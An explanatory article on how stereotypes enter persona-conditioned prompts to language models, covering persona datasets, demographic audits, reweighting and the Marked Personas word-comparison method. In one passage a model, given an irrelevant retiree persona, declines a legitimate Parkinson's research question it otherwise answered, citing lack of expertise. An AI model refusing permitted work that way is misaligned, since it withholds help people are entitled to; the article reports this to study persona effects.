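# Stereotypes in persona-conditioned prompts and how neutral persona design reduces them

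## What persona-conditioned prompts are and where stereotypes enter

A persona is a short description of an imagined person. Researchers and developers add a persona to a question or task to make a persona-conditioned prompt, which they give to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A persona can be as short as one word. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) uses single attributes such as "Female" or "Muslim", as well as slightly fuller personas that combine an age, a gender and an ethnicity. Other personas, like those in *ChronoDossier* (2026), are long biographies. A persona dataset is a collection of personas made for reuse in many prompts. Persona Hub, for example, contains a billion personas drawn automatically from web data.

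The word "persona" has two older uses. Designers of software and products use a persona to represent a group of real users, while researchers in language processing use the word for the role or personality of a chatbot (Amin, Salminen and colleagues, 2025, *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI*). Persona-conditioned prompts borrow from both.

Here is one complete prompt, invented for illustration:

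> I am a 41-year-old Pakistani woman from Bradford. I clean offices at night, sleep about five hours a day and take ibuprofen most days. I have had a headache almost every day for three weeks. Should I see a doctor, or can I wait?

The first two sentences are the persona and the last two are the question. Our running example, also invented, is a team that wants to know whether its health-information assistant serves different people equally well. The team has 200 personas and 50 health questions, and it joins every persona to every question to make 10,000 prompts. It also asks the assistant the 50 questions without a persona. The answers to these are the no-persona baseline, which the team uses to see what a persona changes.

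Model testing of this kind is one of four main uses of persona-conditioned prompts. To produce synthetic training data, developers ask a model to write texts for or about many personas, so that the texts vary, and then train a model on them. In survey simulation, a model answers a questionnaire as each member of an imagined population. *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (2026) builds its personas from the records of real respondents to the World Values Survey. In personalization, a product adds a stored description of the user to that user's questions, so the person is real but the prompt has the same form.

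### The person asking and the person the model plays

The headache prompt contains an asker persona, which describes the user who puts the question. The team could use the same details as an assigned persona, which the model has to adopt when it answers:

> You are a 41-year-old Pakistani woman from Bradford. You clean offices at night, sleep about five hours a day and take ibuprofen most days. You have had a headache almost every day for three weeks. Would you see a doctor or wait?

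Changing the pronoun changes what counts as a good answer. A woman who asks for advice should get the same advice as anyone else with her symptoms, except where her age, sex or history matters medically. A model that plays her should instead predict what she would do, which may rightly differ from what a retired engineer would do. Stereotyping of an asker persona therefore appears as a difference in advice that has no medical justification. When the persona is assigned to the model, stereotyping appears as a stock character, such as a woman who will not see a doctor before her husband agrees.

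The literature makes the same distinction in other terms. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang et al., 2024) uses "role-playing" when the persona belongs to the model and "personalization" when it belongs to the user. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee et al., 2025) uses "inquiry persona" for the person who asks.

Models sometimes confuse the user's persona with their own. Akpinar and colleagues describe a case in which a user presented as an orthodontist asks which river flows through the Iron Gate gorge. The model had correctly named the Danube when the question came without a persona, but with the persona it replied that "as an orthodontist" its knowledge lay in dentistry. The researchers found this kind of confusion in 35 of 2,000 sampled cases where a persona had changed whether the answer was correct, so it was rare, at least in the 2024 and 2025 models they tested.

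Some tests use an assigned persona to stand in for a user. In *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of mental-health chatbots, a language model adopts one of 100 personas and talks to the chatbot as that person. If the model plays the person as a stereotype, the test measures how the chatbot responds to a stereotype instead of a realistic user. To reduce this risk, *VERA-MH* leaves race out of the personas and does not give their names to the model that plays them.

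### Stereotypes, protected attributes and proxies

Here, a stereotype is a trait that people widely attribute to a social group and apply to individuals because they belong to it. Human rights bodies separate the belief from the practice. *Judicial Gender Stereotyping and Women's Access to Justice* (Birga, 2015), a slide deck for the UN human rights office, defines a stereotype as a generalized view of a group's characteristics or roles, and stereotyping as applying that view to an individual member. EIGE, the European Union's gender equality institute, adds that the trait is attributed on the "sole basis" of membership. Under that condition, one female nurse persona is not a stereotype, since many nurses are women. But if all 15 nurses among the team's 200 personas are women, something other than information about individuals has determined their sex, and the team can see this only by looking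 at the whole dataset.

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. These attributes differ by country. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Race includes colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins. The list does not include occupation, income or place of residence. Under the Act, the woman in the headache prompt has three stated protected attributes: her age, sex and race.

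Bradford and the cleaning job are not protected attributes, but they can act as proxies, details from which someone can guess a protected attribute. Names are the most familiar proxies, but working hours can also be one. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gives an example in *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* If more women than men in a sector work part-time, a model that uses working hours to recommend redundancies may discriminate by sex without receiving anyone's sex. The regulator concludes that removing protected characteristics from the data does not guarantee the intended result.

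A neutral persona states no protected attributes and describes the person by task-relevant details. The neutral form of the example would be "I work at night, sleep about five hours a day and take ibuprofen most days." It keeps the details relevant to a headache and drops the protected attributes. It also drops the job title and city, since a doctor would have little use for either. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "neutral" differently, to describe an approach that states demographic attributes plainly, with no backstory or role-play instructions.

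The word "neutral" covers only what a persona states, not what a model infers from it. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a person, typically an occupation and one or two hobbies, and asked for six kinds of personalized text, from a gift suggestion to a description of the person's apartment. A separate model then sorted 143,616 claims about the people by whether the three facts supported them. On average, 41.6% of a model's claims lacked support, and no model stayed below 35%. Most of the unsupported claims were inventions, but about a quarter (10.5% of all claims) were stereotypes, which were assumptions based on a demographic group or an occupation.

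These figures need careful interpretation. A model cannot describe an apartment it knows nothing about without making things up, and a health question leaves less room for invention than a dating profile does. The share of unsupported claims ranged from 27% on the most concrete task to 59% on the most imaginative. The stereotypes also include ones about occupations, which are not legally protected. Still, when given only three harmless facts, every model began adding other details about the person.

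### Four points of entry

Stereotypes can enter the team's 10,000 prompts and answers at four points, and how many prompts a mistake affects depends on where it happens.

Stereotyping begins with who is in the dataset. A dataset can leave a group out, or include it only in certain combinations, so that every Muslim is devout and every wheelchair user is unemployed. In *VERA-MH*, clinicians fixed the shares of high, medium, low and no suicide risk, and the team then avoided such pairings by assigning the other characteristics at random and independently of one another. Any difference in risk between groups is therefore due to chance. However, random assignment ignores real correlations and can produce unlikely people.

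The opposite approach is to let a model decide the persona's attributes. For *The Personality Trap* (2026), researchers gave five models the personality-questionnaire answers of 826 simulated people and asked for full personas, including demographic attributes that the questionnaire did not cover. The models had to guess what sort of person is anxious or outgoing, and such guesses can introduce stereotypes directly. Amin and colleagues found that many studies use synthetic data to build personas, with 26 of 81 using it alone and another 14 mixing it with real data.

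The next choice is which attributes to record. In *Using AI for User Representation*, Salminen, Amin and Jansen (2025) collected 83 prompts from 27 articles in which researchers had asked models for personas. The researchers requested 150 attributes, 78 of them demographic. The most common were age (16 requests), name (12), and occupation and gender (11 each). Goals and needs, which one might expect to matter more to a designer, got two requests each. Race and ethnicity together got only three, but a name often lets a reader guess both.

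Such a template affects every persona created from it. If the health team's form has a field for national origin but none for current medication, all 200 personas will give the assistant material for assumptions about origin but no information about drug interactions. Demographic attributes are also weaker evidence about individuals than their popularity suggests. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites a regression analysis by Hu and Collier, who found that attributes such as gender, age and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgments on most subjective labelling tasks. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts a sensible requirement from earlier work that attributes irrelevant to a task should not affect how well a model performs it. It also points out that most studies never separated relevant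 from irrelevant attributes.

Stereotypes can also enter when someone words the description. Two personas can have the same attributes but different wording, such as "a Pakistani woman who cleans offices" and "a resilient Pakistani woman who quietly sacrifices everything for her family". The second is a stereotype, even though it sounds kind. Writers also tend to mention an identity only when it differs from what they assume is the default, which linguists study as markedness. When a model writes the description, the effects can go well beyond tone. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that simulated opinions became more skewed as the personas contained more model-written content. The health team pairs each persona with all 50 questions, so one badly worded persona spoils 50 prompts.

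The last place stereotypes can enter is the model's answer, even when the persona itself has no flaws. Not all variation between answers is due to personas, because models give different replies even to the same prompt and react to small changes in wording. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, tested whether personas cause more variation than rewording does. They assigned 162 personas to seven models and compared the spread of the results with the spread across 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". The personas produced more variation in every model and on every dataset. This shows that models respond to personas, but it doesn't show that the responses are stereotyped, because a persona can also change an answer for good reasons.

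The team can rewrite its personas, but it probably cannot change what the model learned in training. Neutral design therefore affects the answers only indirectly, by giving the model fewer cues that could trigger stereotypes, and how well this works has to be tested.

### Harm to a group and worse service to a user

Stereotypes in these prompts can do two kinds of harm, and a test for one can miss the other. The first is harm to the group portrayed. If a model writes thousands of training texts in which Pakistani women defer to their husbands, it spreads a false picture of people who never used the system. The picture can be false even when no single text is offensive, because the model may portray the group's members as more alike than they are. In its ethics statement, *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) lists the risks of repeating stereotypes and of losing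 variation within groups.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI, uses the term first-person fairness for the absence of harm, such as worse service, to the person asking, in contrast to fairness toward people whom a system judges, such as loan applicants. The researchers changed the user's name in real chat requests and separately measured the quality of the answers and whether a pair of answers reinforced a harmful stereotype, as when Mary is advised to become a nurse and John a doctor. Quality did not differ significantly between women's and men's names. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of answer pairs overall, but in more than 2% when users asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the comparison, to write a story. These low rates may not carry over to persona-conditioned prompts, because a persona that states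 sex, origin and job gives a model much more to react to than a first name does.

A persona can also make an answer worse without introducing stereotyped language. Akpinar and colleagues asked a model a research question about knee strength and walking in Parkinson's disease and got a correct answer. When the prompt described the asker as a retiree who volunteers to preserve Salvation Army records, the reply cited a lack of expertise and referred him to a medical professional. A search for stereotyped language would miss this problem, which shows up only in comparison with the no-persona answer. The reply may reflect an assumption about older people, or the irrelevant persona may have disrupted the answer. To tell these apart, the health team would need a second persona that differs from the retiree only in age.

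## Choosing where the personas come from

The health team can download its 200 personas from a collection that a model inferred from web text, sample them from population statistics and have a model write them up, or ask a model to invent them. Many datasets mix these three methods, but each method leaves out different people and links jobs, ages and origins differently. If the team knows where its personas came from, it can tell which skews to look for before reading them.

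### Personas inferred from web text

*Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Persona Hub, the best-known collection of this kind. Its billion personas were meant to vary synthetic training data, since a math problem for a nurse will differ from one for a truck driver. Other researchers have since used them for other purposes, such as asking a model factual questions.

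According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the method has two steps. In text-to-persona, a model reads a web text and infers a person plausibly connected with it, so an article about dressing wounds might yield a nurse. In persona-to-persona, the model takes an existing persona and proposes someone related to that person, such as one of the nurse's patients. The second step, which the developers repeated for up to six rounds, is meant to reach people who leave few traces on the web, such as children.

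Both steps introduce skew. Text-to-persona favors people whose work and interests fill web pages, and the model has to guess who they are. Persona-to-persona adds some of the people this misses, but it derives them from their relationships to other personas, so a group can end up in the dataset in only one role. A child added as a nurse's patient is likely to be sick, and a refugee added through an aid worker is likely to need aid.

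Measuring these skews is difficult because most of the descriptions state few demographic attributes. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, searched a million Persona Hub records and found 1,591 in which both sex and occupation were clear. In these records, the share of women was about 1.5 times the US figure among software developers and a fifth below it among teachers. So few records are weak evidence about the whole collection, which was never meant to mirror the US population. The lack of demographic detail suits a team that wants neutral personas, but it also prevents the team from checking who is in the dataset.

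On the *Persona Hub* project page (2024), Tencent AI Lab announced an initial public release of 200,000 personas, far fewer than the headline number. It also warned that the data, which came from GPT-4, Llama-3 and Qwen, may contain biases.

A model can also infer a persona from many texts by the same person, which reduces guesswork. *Synthia* (2025) does this with posts from the social network Bluesky, after removing account names, email addresses, phone numbers and all non-English content. The woman in the headache prompt could appear in such a dataset only if she used Bluesky and posted in English.

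### Personas sampled from population statistics

Sampling from official statistics lets the developer control who is in the dataset. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) used this method to build 1,586 American personas for testing whether models can serve people with different values.

The researchers started with individual records from the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey. Ordinary census tables give totals, such as the number of women and the number of farmers, but show little about how attributes combine in one person. The individual records preserve those combinations. The researchers sampled attributes from the records, then used GPT-4 to find self-contradictory profiles, and discarded about 8.5% of all profiles as a result. They added personality traits at the rates found in psychological research and picked values and quirks from a list they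 had written by hand. Finally, GPT-4 filled in open-ended fields such as lifestyle.

The early steps base the personas on real people, but in the later steps a model can add stereotypes. In the consistency check, GPT-4 should reject a child with a large salary, but it could also reject a real though unusual combination, which would make the personas more typical than the real population. The dataset also covers only the United States, a limit that Castricato and colleagues acknowledge.

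They paired personas with questions at random, so that no group became tied to the topics it supposedly cares about. The health team's plan to pair every persona with every question also prevents this.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) applies the approach on a much larger scale, with 6 million synthetic Americans validated against census distributions. The Korean edition, released in April 2026, has a million records of adults aged 19 to 99. A statistical model generates each person's attributes, and a language model then writes seven descriptions covering areas such as work, travel and family.

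A dataset can match the census on each attribute separately and still get the combinations wrong. For example, it can have the correct share of women and of machine operators, but far too many female machine operators. NVIDIA warns of this problem in its documentation, which explains that sex, income, education and field of study influence a Korean persona's occupation independently of one another.

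Bae compared the Korean personas with official statistics and found a close match for age, sex and province, but a much worse one for occupation. Women made up 29% of machine operators in the dataset, against 10% in the official figures, and 40% of managers, against 19%. The dataset had too few women in clerical work, where they are the majority. About 1% of its men aged 19 to 25 were on active military duty, although Bae estimates that conscription puts 26–29% of men aged 19 to 22 in service.

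The size of the occupational mismatch depends partly on how the 2,120 free-text job titles are sorted into official categories. One sorting put the dataset below Bae's cut-off for an acceptable match and another put it slightly above, but both showed the same flattening. The American edition had a similar pattern, with the share of women among construction laborers more than twelve times the official figure.

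Unlike a stereotype, this error makes men's and women's jobs look more alike than they are. It would do little harm to the health team, which wants to see how the assistant reacts to different people and may even prefer sex and occupation to vary separately. But it is a serious error for someone who wants to estimate how Korean machine operators would vote. Bae similarly recommends the dataset for testing software and prompts but not for estimating facts about the population.

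### Personas invented by a model

Asking a model for personas is the quickest method and gives the developer the least control. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) audited personas produced this way. They gave GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium the same short request for a profile of a United States worker in each of 41 occupations. Each profile had to include a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. For each occupation, the researchers collected 1,000 profiles from DeepSeek and 10,000 from each of the other models. They sent every request separately, so a model could not balance one profile against another.

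The benchmark was the 2023 figures of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Averaged over occupations and models, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points too low and that of Black workers 9 points too low. Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12. Because Black workers form a much smaller share of the workforce than White workers, the 9-point gap removed them almost completely from many occupations.

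Housekeepers are the clearest example. All four models portrayed nearly all of them as Hispanic, about 48 percentage points above the official share. Gemini, which came closest to realistic racial variety overall, made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic.

Part of the White shortfall probably comes from how people are labeled. The American statistics can count one person as both Hispanic and White, whereas the models gave fewer than 1% of their personas more than one label. Labeling a worker only as Hispanic may lower the White share without changing who the worker is. Double counting cannot explain the results for housekeepers or the missing Black workers.

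The models also gave most occupations a single gender. In the typical occupation, every DeepSeek and Mistral profile had the same gender. Sometimes it was the opposite of the real majority. Women are 23% of American chefs, yet all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 85% of software developers women, against 20% in reality. The researchers suggest that safety training overcorrected some of the models. A team that asks such a model for 15 software developers would still get a nearly uniform group, but of women instead of men.

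### Constant shifts and exaggerated skews

An average gap can hide two different errors. Suppose a group holds 5% of the jobs in one occupation and 30% in another. A constant shift in a model's estimates might produce 10% and 35%, adding five points to each. Exaggeration might produce 2% and 60%, lowering the smaller share and raising the larger one. The second error turns a difference between occupations into a stereotype about who does which job.

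Van der Linden and colleagues separated the two by fitting a curve for each group that relates its share in the models' personas to its official share across the 41 occupations. The height of the curve at a typical occupation gives the shift. Its steepness gives the exaggeration, which is positive when the models widen existing differences and negative when they shrink them.

| Group | Average gap (points) | Shift at a typical occupation (points) | Exaggeration |
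|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32.1 | +1.13 |
| Black | −9 | −10.8 | −0.89 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 | +0.43 |
| Asian | +12 | +3.4 | +2.10 |

For Asian workers, the shift in a typical occupation is small, but extreme cases raise the average. Among biologists, for example, Mistral overshot the official Asian share by 87 percentage points. Asking for fewer Asian personas overall would not fix this, because the error is in how the group is linked to particular jobs.

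The negative value for Black workers means that the models shrink differences between occupations. This is not an improvement, because they do so by leaving Black workers out almost everywhere. In GPT-4's output, the few who remained were concentrated in jobs such as security guard and bus driver.

The audit has limits. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that the labor statistics reflect past discrimination, so matching them is not the same as being fair. They also tested only one wording of the request, and providers have since retired some of the model versions, so current models may produce different numbers. Still, four models from three countries made similar errors, so switching from one to another is unlikely to eliminate the skew.

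### What happens as a model writes more of the persona

Personas can combine sampled and invented details in different proportions. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* tested this range by building personas at four levels. The simplest contained only basic demographic attributes taken from population data. A model wrote more at each further level, first adding factual details, then opinions and other subjective traits, and finally a free-form description.

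The researchers then had models vote as these personas in the 2024 US presidential election. As the model-written share grew, the results moved further from the real ones and toward the Democratic candidate, until she won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections drifted the same way, even though the models had probably seen those results in training. The drift remained when one model wrote the personas and another cast the votes. The descriptions also became more positive as the model wrote more of them.

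The model that casts the votes could also skew them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) raises this possibility after finding that simulated votes leaned too far toward the Democrats in all nine states it tested. But a bias in the voting step alone would affect all four levels about equally, whereas the lean grew from level to level. Model-written details therefore seem to be at least part of the cause, though longer descriptions also give the voting model more to react to.

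Although a political lean is not a demographic stereotype, it shows that a model's additions shift the whole population in one direction across thousands of personas. The positive tone matters more for the health team. If a model tends to write about contented people, the personas may lack the money worries, bad housing and untreated illness that make some health questions hard to answer. To limit this, the team could choose the attributes itself and use the model only to turn them into sentences.

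### PersonaFactory's attempt to remove a skew

*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes a bank of 743,010 personas whose developers took this route after finding problems in early versions. The bank is used to rewrite existing chat messages in the voices of different users, so each persona has a background and a typing style. In the early versions, the most common occupations in Switzerland were watchmaker and software engineer, and Eastern Europe and Asia had too many agricultural workers.

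The developers responded by separating occupation from place. They compiled lists of 177 countries, 599 regions and 575 occupations, and drew each occupation without regard to the region. Three models then filled in the rest of each profile. Another model scored the profiles for coherence, realism and stereotypes. It flagged only 0.2% for more than trivial stereotyping, and the developers kept about 95% of the profiles.

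That low figure is weak evidence about the kind of skew that prompted the redesign, because the judge read one profile at a time. A surplus of Swiss watchmakers, like the 15 female nurses, shows up only when you count across the dataset.

As in the Korean dataset, independent sampling also erases real differences, such as the larger share of farmers in some regions. This loss is acceptable when generating varied training data, but not when estimating public opinion in a country.

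The bank keeps other links between attributes. The developers matched a persona's skill with technology to its occupation, and they instructed the models to derive typing style from age, education, native language and technical skill. This makes each profile more coherent, but it could also lead the models to write every older person as a clumsy typist. All personas are between 18 and 80. The developers excluded minors because they considered it unethical to simulate them. A health team would therefore need another source for personas of teenagers under 18 and patients over 80.

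### The reference population can change the verdict

Whether a dataset underrepresents a group depends on which population it should represent. Song and Hong (2026) examined this in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, using NVIDIA's Korean personas. They divided the million records into 204 cells by sex, six age groups and 17 provinces, and compared each cell's share with official figures. They measured the difference with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. This distance is an upper limit on the error in the share of any group made up of these cells.

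The limit for the same personas varied with the population data they were compared against. It was 1.81 percentage points against the resident register of April 2026, the month of the dataset's release, and 0.56 against the 2024 census count of Korean nationals. Against the full 2024 census, which includes almost two million adult foreign residents, it was 1.42.

The choice of reference also changed which group seemed to be underrepresented. Compared with the April 2026 register, the dataset's share of people aged 70 and over was 1.13 points too low. Compared with the January 2025 register, the gap almost disappeared, because the real population had aged between the two dates. A reader who saw only the first comparison could easily conclude that the model underrepresents old people. A team should therefore decide which population it wants to represent, and as of what date, before it calls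 a dataset biased.

These differences are small compared with the 20-point errors Bae found for some occupations in the same dataset. They still matter for precise estimates, and a larger dataset does not remove them. An error of 1.81 points equals the margin of error of a survey of about 2,900 people, although the dataset has a million records. The same caution applies to *MatrAIx* (2026), a bank of 8.3 billion records that combines sampled personas with information from biographies, reviews and surveys. Its size makes rare combinations easier to find but is not evidence that they occur at realistic rates.

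### What reweighting can and cannot correct

A team can correct wrong proportions without replacing any personas by weighting each persona when it averages the results. Each persona's weight is its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the dataset.

Suppose a group makes up 13% of the population but only 5% of 1,000 personas. Each of its 50 personas gets a weight of 0.13 ÷ 0.05 = 2.6, and each of the other 950 gets a weight of 0.87 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.916. The group's personas then count as 130 out of 1,000, which matches its share of the population.

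The correction costs precision, because the average now leans heavily on 50 personas. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

Here the weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 50 × 2.6² + 950 × 0.916², or about 1,135. The effective sample size is 1,000² ÷ 1,135, or about 880, so the weighted average is about as precise as one from 880 equally weighted personas.

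Song and Hong tried two weighting methods on the Korean dataset. The simpler one weights each of the 204 cells directly, which makes the dataset match the reference exactly on sex, age and province combined. The other, called raking, uses only the separate totals for sex, age group and province, and adjusts the weights to each in turn until all three fit. Raking reduced the maximum error from 1.81 to 0.73 points, leaving some errors in the combinations. Both methods reduced precision very little, because the proportions were already nearly right and no weight exceeded 1.24.

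Neither method can add people who are missing. When Song and Hong split the data by single years of age, 25 cells contained no personas, and no weight can increase a count of zero. Very small groups are almost as much of a problem. Only about ten of Gemini's 10,000 housekeepers were not Hispanic. Restoring the official proportions would mean giving each of them a weight of several hundred, so these few invented biographies would represent about half the occupation.

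The weights also correct only the attributes used to calculate them. Adjusting for sex, age and province does not fix the problems with female machine operators or missing conscripts. Weights are also of little use to a team that compares groups, as the health team does, because a comparison between the group of 50 and everyone else still relies on 50 personas. Such a team should sample enough people from each group from the start, even if the full sample no longer resembles the population.

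Most importantly, weighting does not change the persona descriptions. If 20 of the 50 personas portray a woman who defers to her husband about her own health, those 20 count as 52 after the correction. The group then has its proper share of the results, but the stereotype also has more influence on them.

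## Checking persona descriptions for stereotypes

Once the health team has its 200 personas, it can check their wording before it attaches any questions. It could count how often the personas use words from a list of stereotypes about a group, then rewrite the descriptions that contain them. This takes little work and is easy to explain, but it works badly on text by language models, which tend to avoid the insulting words on such lists and use the flattering ones.

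*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) checked personas written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 against lists of American stereotypes about Black and White people that psychologists had compiled ten years earlier. The list for Black people includes "criminal", "violent" and "lazy", but also "tall" and "athletic". The models never used the insulting entries, so a check for negative words would have found nothing. But words from the lists made up a larger share of the models' personas than of descriptions that people had written from the same prompt.

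Counting flattering words as well did not fix the check. GPT-3.5 described White men as tall and athletic too, and its White personas contained more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its Black personas did. The list also missed language that most readers would notice. In one GPT-4 persona, a Black woman looks in the mirror and sees "unspoken strength and resilience" in her eyes and hair that is "wild and free, just like me".

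Sentiment scores have the same weakness. They measure how positive a text is, from −1 to +1. The personas averaged 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5, so a team that searched for hostile text would have approved nearly all of them.

### The Marked Personas method

Cheng and colleagues therefore gave up the list and identified words by comparing groups. In American English the default identity is usually White and male, so a writer may mention "a Black doctor" but rarely "a White doctor". The researchers call the default groups unmarked and the others marked, a distinction known as markedness. They collect descriptions of a marked group and of an unmarked reference group, then look for words that are significantly more common in the descriptions of the marked group.

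Comparing raw frequencies would give too much weight to rare words, so the method uses odds, which are a word's count divided by the count of all other words. It takes the logarithm of the odds in each set of texts and subtracts one from the other. The result is zero if the word is equally common in both. To steady the figures for rare words, the method first adds counts from a background sample of text to both sides, which statisticians call a Dirichlet prior. Dividing the difference by its estimated standard error then gives a z-score. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), who applied the method to newer models in *A Tale of Two Identities*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

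z = [ln((a + p) ÷ (A − a + P − p)) − ln((b + p) ÷ (B − b + P − p))] ÷ √(1 ÷ (a + p) + 1 ÷ (b + p))

Here a is the word's count among the A words about the marked group, b is its count among the B words about the reference group, and p is its count among the P words of the prior.

Suppose "resilient" occurs 40 times in 10,000 words about Black women, 10 times in 10,000 words about the reference group and 5 times in a prior of 1,000 words. The adjusted odds are 45 ÷ 10,955 and 15 ÷ 10,985, and their logarithms differ by 1.10. The standard error is √(1/45 + 1/15), or 0.298. Dividing 1.10 by 0.298 gives a z-score of about 3.7.

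The method keeps words with a z-score above 1.96. If a word were equally common in both groups, its score would be that far from zero, in either direction, only about 5% of the time. "Resilient" scores well above the threshold. A word used four times in one group and never in the other would have an infinite ratio without the prior, but with it the z-score is about 1.1, so the method drops the word.

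The choice of prior can change the result, so scores from studies with different priors are not comparable. If the two sets of 10,000 words serve as the prior, "resilient" scores only 2.4, although it still has 40 uses against 10. The threshold also applies to each word separately. In personas with 2,000 different words, up to about 50 could pass by chance even if the groups did not differ, so a single word that passes is weak evidence of a difference. Cheng and colleagues guarded against this by ranking the words in two other ways and found that the lists overlapped substantially.

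For a combined identity, the method uses an intersection rule. A word counts as distinctive of Black women only if it scores above 1.96 against both all White personas and all personas of men. This removes many, but not all, words that reflect only race or only gender. For example, "her" still counts as distinctive of Black women because the White personas include men and nonbinary people.

### What the method found in 2023

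The study covered 15 groups, one for each combination of five races or ethnicities and three genders. Cheng and colleagues used six prompts, such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They ran each prompt 15 times per group on each of two models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which produced 2,700 personas.

The distinctive words for White personas mostly described appearance plainly, such as "blue", "blonde" and "freckles". The words for Asian women included "petite", "delicate" and "silky", and the words for Latina women included "vibrant" and "curvaceous". Words such as "culture", "heritage" and "proud" set several marked groups apart from White people, as if ancestry were the main thing to know about them. "Resilient" and "resilience" appeared mainly in descriptions of Black women and other women of color. Although complimentary, these words are a particular concern for a health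 test. The researchers cite work that links the ideal of the strong Black woman to psychological distress and poor health, and a persona built around strength may also play down her symptoms.

In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was distinctive only of women, and "leader" and "powerful" only of Black people. Cheng and colleagues suspect that these words came from attempts to mitigate bias. But praising only women for their independence implies that independence is noteworthy in a woman.

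The researchers also tried ChatGPT, which sometimes declined to describe a person by race. Its refusals depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The phrase "language model", a sign of refusal, appeared in every answer to two of the six prompts and in no answers to two others. A model that refuses one request for a persona may still write a stereotyped one when a developer rephrases the request.

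All these models are now several generations old, so the word lists are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful, and later researchers have applied it to newer models.

### Comparing AI personas with people's own descriptions

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves, including "Please describe your average day." The team then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer the same questions in the role of personas matching the participants. Each model did this at four levels of detail, from race alone to a full profile with age, sex, occupation, nationality and relationship status. The researchers finished collecting the resulting 1,512 personas in May 2025.

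The words that distinguished the models' personas from White ones included "resilience", "justice" and "jazz" for Black personas, "immigrant" and "kimchi" for Asian personas, and "abuela" and "salsa" for Hispanic personas. The Black participants' own distinctive words included "career", "tech" and "friendly". Adding detail to the prompt did not remove the racially coded words, even when it included the full profile.

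An earlier version of the paper, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2025), includes a woman's description of herself and one GPT-4o wrote from her full profile. The woman, who is Black, in her early fifties and manages engineering projects, wrote that she had five children, volunteered as a patient advocate and spent too much time in doctors' offices because of an impaired immune system. GPT-4o named resilience as a defining trait and described years as the only woman and person of color in the room. The model could not have known about her illness or her children, but it did know her job, and it wrote about that in terms of race and gender.

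The table compares the two kinds of text on two further measures. Positivity is the average sentiment score that a neural classifier gives the texts in each group. Variety, which the researchers call semantic diversity, is the average distance between all pairs of texts in a group. To measure distance, they convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The AI variety scores come from the prompts that stated only race.

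| Group | Positivity, AI | Positivity, people | Variety, AI | Variety, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.81 | 0.55 | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.72 | 0.53 | 1.10 | 1.91 |
| Asian | 0.74 | 0.66 | 1.11 | 1.86 |
| Hispanic | 0.81 | 0.48 | 1.19 | 1.97 |
| White | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.68 | 1.92 |

The models were more positive than people about every group. As Narayanan Venkit and colleagues note, the gap was especially large for Hispanic and Black personas, but it was smaller for Asian personas than for White ones. Excess positivity seems to be a general tendency of these models more than a reliable sign of racial stereotyping.

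The variety scores are stronger evidence of flattening, the portrayal of a group's members as more alike than they are. The White personas varied far more than the others, although their prompts were equally sparse. The groups of human participants scored about the same as one another. Some loss of variety was inevitable, since a prompt that states only race gives the model nothing else to vary. Full profiles raised the models' overall average from 1.62 to 1.71, still below the human average of 1.91.

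The scale of the scores is odd because the paper's formula cannot produce values much above 1 for groups of this size. The researchers presumably doubled the scores, which would not affect the comparison between groups.

### Measuring links between attributes

Stereotypes can also lie in how attributes combine, as with the 15 nurses who are all women. Researchers often measure such links with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two attributes are unrelated and 1 when the link is as strong as it can be:

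V = √(χ² ÷ (n × (k − 1)))

χ² measures how far the actual counts are from those expected if the attributes were unrelated, n is the number of personas, and k is the number of categories in whichever attribute has fewer. Suppose half the team's 200 personas are women. If sex and nursing were unrelated, seven or eight of the 15 nurses should be men. None are, so χ² is 16.2 and V is about 0.28.

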